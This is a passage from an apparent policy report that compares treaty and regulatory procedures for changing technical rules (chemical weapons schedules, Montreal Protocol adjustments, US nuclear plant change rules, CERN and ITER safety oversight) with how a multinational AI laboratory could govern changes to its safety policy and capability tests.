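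In a joint laboratory, the member governments could act on what was disclosed, because they would control the budget and could replace the director. The treaty could keep the American duty to justify each material change but require the justification before the change takes effect, which would give the council time to object. It would still need to define "material" so that management could not decide alone which changes qualify.

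## Treaties with a fast procedure for technical changes: chemical weapons and the ozone layer

Two treaties, one on chemical weapons and one on the ozone layer, let governments make technical changes without every country having to ratify each one. A treaty change normally binds only the states that have accepted it, and acceptance often needs a vote in parliament, which can take years. To avoid this delay, the negotiators wrote a simpler procedure for certain changes into the original treaties. Any state that ratified one of them agreed in advance to changes made this way, including ones it might dislike.

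This requires separating the technical parts of the text from the rest. The articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention contain the main promises, above all never to make or use chemical weapons, and three annexes contain the detail. NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide by India's authority for the treaty, describes the longest annex, which sets out how inspectors work. Another annex lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers the most toxic known warfare agents, and Costanzi Research notes that the duties to declare these chemicals and admit inspectors are particularly strict.

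A chemical weapon can be illegal even if the chemical is not on any of the convention's lists, called schedules. The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", as reproduced in *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The general ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose, so an outdated list weakens the monitoring but leaves the ban intact. A joint laboratory could similarly protect itself with a general duty not to release a model that could cause a catastrophe, whether or not the model meets the wording of a capability threshold.

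### Two routes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can propose an amendment. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, circulates the text. If at least a third of the members say within 30 days that they want to discuss it further, all members meet in an Amendment Conference, no sooner than 60 days after the text went out. The amendment passes if a majority of all members vote for it and none votes against. It takes effect for all members, including those that abstained, 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it, so a single supporter can block it by never ratifying.

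Changes to the annexes can follow a simpler route if they concern only administrative or technical matters. Changes to the lists of chemicals always follow it:

1. A member state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it on to all the others.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate what the change would mean for the convention.
3. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected member states, examines the proposal, including whether it really is technical. It has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend approval or rejection.
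4. The member states then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
5. If even one state objects, the Conference of all the members decides at its next session.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Executive Council recommends another period or the Conference sets one.

If everyone uses the full time allowed and nobody objects, the process takes about 360 days, which is fast only compared with ratification.

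Under this non-objection procedure, any one member of the convention can stop a change from taking effect automatically, whereas the EU's procedure for its compute threshold needs a majority to object. The objection only moves the decision to the Conference, which can approve the change by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. Members can also object to a rejection, so a state whose proposal the Executive Council has turned down can object and have the full membership look at it again.

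In the invented laboratory with twelve governments, the equivalent rule would let any one of them force a council vote, in which nine votes would still pass the change. This would help a lone government that had noticed something the others had missed. Under the rule suggested earlier, in which four governments must object, that government would have to persuade three others before the deadline.

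Article XV also partly solves the problem of defining a "material" change. It lists provisions that members can never change by the simple route, even if the change looks technical. These include the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand at a site in another, and two sections of the annex on confidential information. For everything else in the annexes, member states rather than the OPCW's management judge whether a proposal is technical, first in the Executive Council and then, if anyone objects, in the Conference.

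### Adding the Novichok agents

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June killed one person. Britain held Russia responsible, and Russia denied it. The poison belonged to a group of Soviet-designed agents commonly called Novichoks, none of which was on the schedules.

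*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes what followed at the OPCW, where Kelle was working at the time. The schedules had not changed since the convention took effect in 1997, although books and scientific papers had discussed Novichoks for years. The OPCW's scientific advisers had considered these agents in 2011, but the published chemical structures were inconsistent and nobody could verify them.

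In April 2018 Italy and Russia each asked the OPCW's staff to help prepare a response. Russia's request was for help drafting a change to the schedules. According to Kelle, those who wanted the staff to do this had not fully understood that only a member state could start the procedure, and the first formal proposal came six months later. A joint laboratory could avoid such a delay by letting its scientific committee propose changes as well as comment on them.

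OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. Russia submitted a rival package of five elements on 29 November 2018. The Executive Council recommended the first proposal by consensus, and Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not block it. In February 2019 the Council voted to reject the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five elements did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

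On 9 April, Russia objected to the approval of its rivals' proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's, so both proposals went to the Conference. The four governments behind them held consultations over the following months. According to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), Russia submitted a modified version in September that took account of the criticism. The Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus.

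| Date | Step for the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Three states submit it | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | Director-General's evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts it | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies members | 420 |
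| 7 June 2020 | Change takes effect | 600 |

The Director-General and the Executive Council used almost all the time they were allowed. Without an objection, the change would have taken effect around mid-October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by roughly eight months. The agents were already illegal as weapons, but during the delay no state had to declare them or admit inspectors under the Schedule 1 rules.

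The delay had some benefits. Two of the four new entries in Schedule 1, a single additional chemical and a group of nerve agents called carbamates, came only from the Russian proposal. The members also avoided outvoting a major military power on a list that they needed it to respect. Whether these benefits justified an eight-month delay is debatable, but the result was better than the ordinary amendment procedure would probably have produced, because Russia could have blocked an amendment with one negative vote. Under the faster procedure, Russia still took part in the decision, although Britain had accused it of the attack, and it could delay the change but not block it alone.

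In August 2020, about two months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. According to Kelle, the agent's structure combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals. He concludes that any list has limits as a way of applying a general ban, and recommends that the members reaffirm the ban itself.

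Article XV does not distinguish between adding a chemical and removing one, so members could also use the simple route to loosen the schedules. As of 2020, they had not done so. If they tried, they would have to take into account the annex's written criteria for what belongs in each schedule, and any one state could force a vote of the full Conference. The general ban would still cover a chemical after its removal from the list.

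### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, governments can overrule a dissenting state more directly. Members can use an "adjustment" to change how quickly they must cut their production and consumption of substances the treaty already controls. They need an "amendment", which each country must ratify, to add a substance to the treaty's lists or remove one.

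Adjustments take effect for all members at once, but amendments have left members with different obligations because not all of them have ratified each one. By the September 2007 meeting, 186 of the treaty's 191 members had ratified the 1990 amendment, but only 132 had ratified the 1999 amendment, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007).

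The current text of *Article 2*, on the UN Environment Programme's website, sets out the procedure. Members must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and they must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those present and voting, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds all members, normally six months after the UN formally notifies them, and even states that voted against it have no right to opt out.

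The double majority matters when members fall into groups with different interests. Suppose that five of the invented laboratory's twelve governments have large AI industries and seven do not. Eight votes make two-thirds, but a change supported by the seven and only one of the five would fail, because it lacks a majority of the five. A change supported by all five and only three of the seven would also fail. An earlier wording of the rule, which UNEP also publishes, required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled substances. That gave more influence to the countries that consumed the most, much as several proposals for a joint laboratory would give more votes to the countries that pay the most.

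The members can also use adjustments to change the figures for how much each substance damages the ozone layer. The treaty's limits apply to quantities weighted by these figures, so lowering a substance's figure could allow a country to use more of it under the same limit. A laboratory could similarly loosen a capability threshold by choosing an easier test. The Montreal Protocol's members guarded against such loosening by applying the same voting rule to changes in the figures as to changes in the limits.

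### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

The members tightened the treaty considerably by adjustment in September 2007, when they brought forward the end of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These gases, used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners, had replaced more destructive ones and were always meant to be temporary. Under the old timetable, developed countries had until 2030 to phase them out and developing countries until 2040. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* moved both dates forward by ten years and set the following reductions:

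| By | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 75% | – |
| 2013 | – | Freeze at the average of 2009 and 2010 |
| 2015 | 90% | 10% |
| 2020 | 100%, except 0.5% for servicing until 2030 | 35% |
| 2025 | – | 67.5% |
| 2030 | Servicing allowance ends | 100%, except an average of 2.5% a year for servicing until 2040 |

A developing country that used an average of 1,000 tonnes a year in 2009 and 2010 could therefore use 900 tonnes in 2015, 650 in 2020 and 325 in 2025. From 2030 it could use an average of 25 tonnes a year, and only to service existing equipment.

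The treaty requires the members to base adjustments on the assessments of three expert panels, which cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the available technology and its cost. In 2007 the scientific panel named one HCFC as a main contributor to the ozone loss still occurring, and the technology panel recommended a faster phase-out, though its task force had not examined how cost-effective the alternatives were. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic, while the European Community said that alternatives existed for most uses.

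Governments, not the panels, set the dates. They brought six competing proposals and bargained over them for a week, mostly in a closed group. According to IISD, Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the cuts and the money that developing countries would receive to pay for them, and the final decision promised "stable and sufficient" funding. Much of the argument was about the baseline, the years from which each developing country's cuts would be measured. The United States suggested 2008 and 2009, and many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later. If a country's use was growing by 10% a year, moving the baseline one year later raised all its subsequent limits by 10%. The members finally combined the later baseline with larger cuts.

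They never had to use the voting rule. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, a law journal article, reports that all 191 members agreed by consensus. The rule may still have influenced the result, because a government that the others can outvote gains more by bargaining than by refusing to negotiate. A joint laboratory's council would probably need a similar rule to get the same effect, even if it rarely voted.

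The division of work is the most useful feature of this case for a safety policy. The experts judged that faster cuts were needed and possible, while governments decided who would bear the cost and when. The members could separate these questions because the experts broadly agreed that HCFCs destroy ozone and nobody at the meeting seriously disputed it.

### When governments loosen a limit

Governments have also loosened the ozone treaty by adjustment. Under UNEP's *Annex III* (2007), developed countries could use their last 0.5% only to service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that existed at the start of 2020. In November 2018 the members allowed three more uses: servicing existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical sprays for treating burns. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* also adds a sentence that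 lets the members permit any further amounts needed for uses they agree are essential.

The decision, reproduced by the UN's environmental treaty portal InforMEA, cites a 2018 report in which the technology panel found a continuing need for HCFCs in laboratories, fire protection and a few other specialized uses. The change took effect on 21 June 2019 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 2018), 224 days after the members adopted it. The members followed the same procedure as for the 2007 tightening, including the six-month wait.

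The loosening was modest, since the 0.5% ceiling stayed where it was for the listed uses. The treaty also limits any larger loosening. Members cannot use an adjustment to take a substance off the lists, they must base any change on the panels' assessments, and neither developing nor developed countries can adopt a change alone. A tightening binds every member, but after a loosening any country may keep stricter rules at home. This last protection would be hard to copy in a joint laboratory, because one government cannot keep a stricter policy for a model that all of them own. At most, it could refuse to allow the model's release on its own territory.

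Exceptions have caused more trouble than adjustments. Developed countries had to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for "critical" uses without a workable alternative. The members kept the right to approve these exceptions themselves, on the advice of a technical committee. In 2003 they could not agree on the exceptions for 2005 and had to call the treaty's first extraordinary meeting. They needed another to finish the exceptions for 2006. At the 2007 meeting they still approved amounts for six countries, including up to 3,962 tonnes for the United States in 2009, minus available stocks.

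This is a slow way to handle exceptions, and an environmental group warned in 2007 that large exceptions would undo the progress on HCFCs. But each exception had a published amount and an end date, and the governments had to approve it again for it to continue. A joint laboratory could likewise let every exception lapse unless its council renews it.

### Where the comparison with an AI laboratory fails

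The timetables of both treaties would be too slow for a safety policy. The chemical schedules went 23 years without a change, while AI companies may revise their policies several times in one year. States also need more time to prepare than a laboratory does. Before the Novichok change took effect, the OPCW's staff had to explain to governments which facilities they would need to declare and open to inspection. A laboratory's safety policy binds only the laboratory, and management can usually change staff practices within days. A treaty could keep the convention's sequence of an expert evaluation, a period for objections and a vote only if somebody objects, but allow days for steps that take months under the convention. It could also put urgent tightening into effect at once, even while an objection is pending, which neither treaty's fast procedure provides for.

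The larger difference is in how people can tell whether a rule applies. A chemist can compare a molecule with the descriptions in Schedule 1. In one of the new Novichok families, for example, certain carbon chains may have up to ten atoms, so a molecule with eleven in one of those chains falls outside that family. After the Salisbury poisoning, several laboratories independently analysed the samples and found the same chemical that Britain had reported. The OPCW's report did not need to call the chemical a Novichok, because its structure identified it.

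Developers cannot tell from an AI model's weights whether it could substantially help somebody make a pathogen. They have to infer this from tests, and the results can remain ambiguous, as they did in Anthropic's biology trial. A model can also become more capable after its release if somebody connects it to better tools, whereas a chemical's structure stays the same.

The closest case in chemistry came before 2018, when the OPCW's advisers had contradictory published structures and no sample to check them against. They could not confirm any of the claims, and the schedules stayed as they were. A joint laboratory would often have to decide with evidence no better than that. A treaty that copied Article XV would settle who controls the wording of a threshold, but it would also have to specify who resolves the disagreement when two competent teams test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.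 The negotiators of the chemical lists could largely leave that question to chemical laboratories.

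## Nuclear plants: which changes an operator may make without the regulator

Operators of American nuclear plants constantly replace equipment and rewrite procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, could not review every change, so it lets each operator decide first whether a change needs approval. The rule for this decision is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59).

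Under the chemical weapons and ozone treaties, governments judge whether a change qualifies for the simpler route. At a nuclear plant, the company that wants the change makes that judgement, and the regulator checks some of its decisions afterwards. The management of a joint laboratory would often be in that company's position.

### The eight criteria

The rule relies on two documents. The technical specifications are operating limits that form part of the plant's licence. The final safety analysis report, which the operator must keep up to date, describes the plant and analyses the accidents the plant has to withstand.

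Under the current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may change the plant or procedures described in the safety report, or run a test that the report does not describe, without asking the NRC. It needs a licence amendment first if the change would alter the technical specifications or do any of the following:

- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
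- make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
- make possible a type of accident that the report does not analyse;
- make possible an equipment malfunction with a different result from those in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
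- depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analyses.

The rule does not define "minimal". For accident consequences, NRC staff proposed that an increase count as minimal if it uses no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit, and stays within a stricter guideline value. In a letter on the NRC's website, an advisory committee objected that nobody had properly justified the 10%, although staff and industry agreed on it. The committee also wanted a fuller discussion of how to manage incremental changes.

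The rule compares each change with the plant as earlier changes have left it, so small increases can add up. Suppose the calculated radiation dose from an accident is 60 units and the limit is 100. The first change may add 4 units, the second 3.6, and so on, each a tenth of the remaining margin. After seven such changes, the operator could have used more than half of the original margin without asking the regulator, unless the guideline value stopped it sooner.

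Under the criterion on methods, an operator may adjust part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". A conservative result is one that makes the plant look less safe. The operator may switch to another method only if the NRC has already approved it for the intended application. Comments on draft guidance, published by the NRC, give as an example of an acceptable adjustment running the same method on a different computer, with results that differ by less than 1%, which is within the method's margin of error.

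### A pump that passes and a pump that fails

In a hypothetical plant, the accident analysis assumes that an emergency cooling pump reaches full flow within 10 seconds, and it gives a dose of 60 units against the limit of 100. The operator wants to replace the pump with a newer model that reaches full flow in 9 seconds, is just as reliable and runs on the same power supply. The technical specifications don't mention the pump. The existing analysis still covers the plant and none of the criteria applies, so the operator records its reasons and installs the pump.

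A cheaper pump needs 12 seconds, so the fuel stays hot for longer and the calculated dose rises by 6 units, from 60 to 66. The margin before the change was 40 units, and an increase counts as minimal only if it is at most a tenth of that, or 4 units. The operator therefore needs a license amendment to make the change.

The operator has to calculate the dose before and after the change with the same method. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* recounts that NRC staff decided in 1997 that comparing results from two different methods is not valid. Suppose a newer computer program gives 61 for the cheaper pump, only 1 unit above the old figure. If that program gives 55 for the old pump, the increase is still 6 units, and the permitted increase is now 4.5. The operator would also need the NRC to have approved the new program for this purpose.

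### What the operator records

For each change it makes under the rule, the operator must write an evaluation explaining why the change did not need a licence amendment. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of procedures and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation.

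Operators first screen each proposed change to decide whether it needs a full evaluation against the eight criteria, and they screen out most changes at this stage. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reports an average of about 475 screenings but only five evaluations per reactor per year. A change that staff wrongly screen out may never appear in the summaries the NRC receives. Inspectors look at a sample of the paperwork every three years.

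### Plans that must stay as effective as before

Section 50.54 has a stricter and simpler test for emergency plans. According to an older NRC notice, an operator needed approval for any change that would make such a plan less effective or leave it short of the legal requirements. The current wording refers to a "reduction in effectiveness", which an NRC presentation ties to the capabilities and resources an operator needs to prepare for and respond to a radiological emergency. The test for security plans is similar.

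An operator can therefore add a warning siren at once, but before it cuts the number of trained responders on the night shift it must, as NRC (2009) clarified, apply for a licence amendment. This writes into law the compromise described at the start, in which tightening needs no consent and loosening does. Section 50.59 departs from this compromise by letting the operator loosen a little without consent, and by requiring consent for a change that creates a new type of accident, even if the change makes the plant safer overall.

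Emergency plans also contain emergency action levels, the closest nuclear equivalent of a capability threshold. These are conditions, such as a certain radiation reading, at which the operator must declare an emergency. An operator can adjust one of these levels without the NRC's approval if the change passes the effectiveness test, but needs approval to replace the whole scheme. In *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, an earlier idea for reform, NRC staff considered dropping the effectiveness test and requiring approval only for a new scheme. Operators would still have had to report each plan change within 30 days of putting it into effect.

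### Millstone and the 1999 revision

Before 1999, an operator needed the NRC's approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". Read literally, this term covered any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident, however slightly. Few changes to a complicated plant can be shown with certainty to carry no such increase, so operators and the NRC's staff applied the rule in their own ways.

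The problem became a public scandal at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. For years, the operator had moved Unit 1's entire reactor core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis treated moving about a third of it as normal. An engineer, George Galatis, objected that the company was doing this without the necessary approval. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service, and Unit 1 never ran again. The mismatch had lasted because nobody had made the company reconcile its practice with its safety report.

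In NRC's *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (1997), the agency's staff stressed the need to apply the rule consistently. The commissioners went further and directed that a new rule allow "minimal" increases in risk (NRC, 1999). The revision of October 1999 introduced the present criteria.

The NRC responded to a scandal over unapproved changes partly by loosening the test for which changes need approval. This was probably right, because when a rule forbids any increase in risk, the people who apply it have to decide for themselves which increases to ignore, and they don't write those decisions down. The NRC allowed much less leeway on methods. In 1999 it said it wanted to leave operators only "a small degree of flexibility" where a new method gave less cautious results.

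### San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in Units 2 and 3 of its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The company concluded under section 50.59 that it did not need a license amendment for the replacements. This was normal practice, since 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under the rule and only six had obtained an amendment first.

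In January 2012, about a year after the replacement, a tube in Unit 3 leaked. Inspections of both units found unexpected wear, and in Unit 3 some tubes had been rubbing against each other. In June 2013 the company announced that it would close both reactors permanently.

The NRC never settled whether the company should have asked for approval. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the team that investigated the leak did not document an answer. Its leader believed the company had not needed an amendment. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell, because the company might not have screened everything it should have. A former deputy head of the regional office thought the company should have applied, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. If he was right, applying would have saved two reactors, but he was judging with hindsight.

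The Inspector General's findings about the NRC's own oversight are firmer. In 2009 inspectors included San Onofre's Unit 2 steam generators in their three-yearly sample of 35 items and accepted the company's reasoning. Specialists who reread the same file after the closure found that some conclusions had too little support and that the company had not listed some changes of method for screening. The Inspector General found "no assurance" that the inspectors had reached the right conclusion. At the average rates, a plant with two reactors makes about 2,850 screening decisions in three years, so a sample of 35 covers roughly 1% of them.

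After the leak, NRC staff also applied the rule more loosely than it is written. The rule requires that a method be approved for the "intended" application, but staff excused two changes of method because the NRC had approved the methods for "similar" applications at other plants. The difference matters because similar steam generators can still differ in the features that make their tubes vibrate.

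The NRC often read the operators' reports late, so the reports did not make up for these weaknesses. Its project managers had 90 days to review each updated safety report and were also supposed to consider the changes made under section 50.59. Of 21 recent reports, they reviewed five on time and nine after more than a year. Only two reviews mentioned the section 50.59 changes. One project manager thought another group in the office read that information, and another thought regional inspectors used it. In NRC (2015), the agency listed 17 improvements, including better assurance that plants comply with section 50.59, though it called its existing tools effective.

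A joint laboratory's council could easily end up in the same position, entitled to reports that nobody is assigned to read. The treaty could require the scientific committee to read them by a deadline. It could also require management to list the changes it screened out, because an inspector who sees only the evaluations management chose to write cannot tell which changes went unevaluated.

### The proposal to relax the rule

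The NRC is rewriting its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025. On 1 July 2026 it released a proposal of more than 550 pages, which included two changes to section 50.59, and it accepted comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

The first change would let operators use probabilistic risk assessments to show that their own changes make accidents or malfunctions at most minimally more likely. These assessments estimate how often accidents would damage the reactor core or release a large amount of radioactivity early. The NRC must have accepted the risk model in an earlier application, and the operator's change must preserve safety margins and the plant's layers of protection.

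The second proposal would let operators change their evaluation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their programme for validating those methods. The NRC would then examine how an operator establishes that a method is credible, instead of examining each method. According to the proposal, the present rule discourages operators from replacing old methods with more accurate ones. Even under the proposal, one general programme would not be enough, and an operator would need an approved process for each method.

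The NRC does not appear to have adopted either change by late November 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that in October the agency called a different rule, on reusing government test data, its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The final rule it published in November concerns hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. However, PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that in June the agency endorsed an industry method as an alternative to the section 50.59 criteria.

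Checking an operator's validation programme takes experienced reviewers, and the NRC is losing them. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May that the agency's most experienced people were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them.

### Replacing a dangerous-capability test

A joint laboratory could copy the criterion on methods more directly than any other part of section 50.59, because a dangerous-capability test is also a method of evaluation. In the invented laboratory, management wanted to replace the practical trial with a written exam. A similar clause would let management adjust the trial by itself, for example by giving the volunteers five days instead of four, if the models then looked at least as dangerous. Management could switch to the exam by itself only if the scientific committee had already approved the exam for this purpose. Approval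 for testing knowledge of chemical weapons would not count, even if the questions were similar. Otherwise, the council would have to decide.

Management would also have to run the same test on the old model and the new one. If the tests differed, a reassuring result might be due to the new test rather than the new model, just as the cheaper pump looked acceptable when the operator changed programs.

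Having the scientific committee approve each new test could be too slow, and Anthropic abandoned prespecified tests for that reason. As a compromise based on the NRC's proposal, the committee could approve management's procedure for validating new tests, separately for each danger, and management could then change tests within that procedure. For biology, the procedure might require management to run the old and new tests on the last five models and explain every disagreement. Five models are a small sample, so agreement on them would not prove that the tests will agree on the next one.

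### The missing numbers

The criteria about "minimal" increases would be much harder to copy. A nuclear operator can say that a change raises a dose from 60 units to 66 because the NRC accepts the analysis that produced the 60. AI developers have few accepted analyses of this kind, as Anthropic found with its sixfold safety margin. If a treaty let the director of a joint laboratory approve minimal increases in risk, the director would have no agreed figure to measure from and could approve almost anything that seemed small at the time.

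Nuclear operators don't always have numerical risk estimates either. Under section 50.59, they may use engineering judgement to decide whether a change needs the regulator's approval, and in 1999 the NRC did not let them use probabilistic risk assessments for that decision. But their judgement draws on decades of experience with plants that change slowly, while an AI laboratory may train several new models in a year.

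Some of the other criteria do not depend on numbers. Staff can ask whether a change makes possible a kind of accident that the safety policy does not analyse. If a laboratory has tested a model only as a chat assistant and now wants it to operate equipment in a biology laboratory, the answer is yes, and the council should decide. The effectiveness test also works without numbers when management removes a protection, such as a guard or a round of testing. It is much less useful when management replaces one protection with another, because someone has to compare the two.

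Both nuclear rules also depend on an outside regulator that can inspect the operator's decisions and punish bad ones. A joint laboratory might have no such regulator unless its host country provided one, as France does for ITER, the international fusion project. Without one, the council would have to employ its own inspectors, who would need enough technical knowledge to tell when management had left a change off the list.

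## CERN and ITER: who sets the safety rules in existing multinational laboratories

CERN and ITER are the closest existing equivalents to a joint AI laboratory. Governments fund both, vote in a council and leave daily management to a Director-General. They differ in who supervises safety. CERN, the particle physics laboratory that the "CERN for AI" proposals are named after, writes its own safety rules and lets its two host states check how it applies them. ITER, the fusion project in southern France, must obey French nuclear safety law, and the French regulator can stop work that the member governments want to continue.

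### CERN's own rules

CERN's founding convention of 1953 gives each member state one vote in the Council, however much it pays. The Council sets scientific, technical and administrative policy, approves the research programme and budget, and appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds majority of all members. The convention does not specifically assign safety rules to the Council. The Director-General issues the safety policy and is responsible for it, and a specialist unit maintains the detailed rules. The Council could intervene because it has power over technical policy, but in practice it mostly delegates safety decisions.

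CERN's largest machines lie under the border between France and Switzerland, so two sets of national rules could apply to the same tunnel. In November 2010 CERN signed an agreement with both governments on radiation protection and the safety of its installations. CERN applies one set of rules to the whole site, and the French nuclear regulator and the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health jointly check them.

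This arrangement relies on cooperation. CERN has immunity from French and Swiss courts, so the three parties would normally have to settle a serious disagreement by negotiation or, as is usual in such agreements, by arbitration. That is tolerable for a dispute about storing radioactive waste, but in a dispute about releasing an AI model, the laboratory would probably have released the model before the arbitrators met.

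### The collider and the end of the world

CERN has also had to judge whether one of its own experiments could cause a global catastrophe. Before it started the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, some people feared that the collisions would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

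CERN had commissioned a study of these dangers, published in 2003, which found none. As the collider's start approached, management asked five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN, to update it. Their main argument was that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years and have caused far more collisions at these energies than the collider ever would. Since the Earth is still here, such collisions are presumably safe. This argument did not depend on any theory of black holes.

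This argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates flies through the Earth at almost the speed of light, whereas the collider might create a black hole slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Two physicists, one of them a member of the group, therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. These stars could not have survived for as long as they have if the black holes were dangerous.

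The Scientific Policy Committee, a group of scientists who advise CERN's Council, reviewed and endorsed the update. Most physicists accepted the conclusion. Two critics sued in Hawaii to stop the machine, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without examining the physics.

The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later raised a subtler objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the main risk may be that their argument is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. A second team that tries to find flaws in the argument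 can therefore reduce the uncertainty more than making the original calculation more precise would.

Fellow particle physicists reviewed CERN's work, and most of them wanted to see the results. An AI laboratory would also struggle to find reviewers who are competent and have no stake in the results. CERN's best evidence was that similar collisions had already happened billions of times in nature, and an AI laboratory would have no equivalent. Its governments would have to decide how much risk to accept based on a much weaker argument, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the director and a committee of colleagues.

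### Why ITER obeys French law

ITER's members are China, the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They are building a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines extremely hot gas with magnets, to show that fusion can supply energy. The machine will use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the neutrons from the fusion reaction will make its parts radioactive.

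According to the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*, the members agreed that the project would follow the host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. Article 14 of the founding agreement contains this commitment, and the agreement's text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The Director-General is responsible for safety and must obtain the French licences.

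Under the agreement, ITER's Council must be unanimous to set the total budget or choose the Director-General. On most other matters the members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions. A Council decision on anything covered by Article 14 also needs the consent of Euratom, the "Host Party". The other six members therefore cannot outvote Euratom on safety, and even a unanimous Council could not excuse ITER from a requirement of French law without changing the agreement.

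The members still have a say in the general principles. ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026) records that all seven signed a new policy on safety, security, quality and environmental protection in November 2025. It also describes an internal safety section that does its own inspections, separately from the teams building the machine. But ITER Organization answers to the French government and its regulator, ASNR, for nuclear safety (ASNR was called ASN until it merged with its technical institute in January 2025).

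### The refusal of January 2022

France authorised the construction of ITER in 2012. A year later ASN, the French nuclear regulator, set a hold point before the welding of the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place. At a hold point, the operator must stop until the regulator agrees that it may continue. Perrier (2022), who was ITER's head of safety and quality, explains in *The next step in ITER licensing* that ITER regards the welding as irreversible.

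ITER asked for permission on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. It refused a week before the deadline. Its letter, ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), gives the reasons:

- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than the design limit allowed.
- ITER's maps of radiation levels did not show that workers would be safe, partly because they did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time.
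- ITER had not finished designing the radiation shielding.
- ITER was very unsure how much radioactive material an accident could set loose.
- ITER's model of the building left out recent changes in weight, the most extreme earthquakes, and the fact that the concrete slab under the machine had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings.
- The first two vessel sections had the wrong dimensions, so the planned methods of welding them and inspecting the welds might not work.

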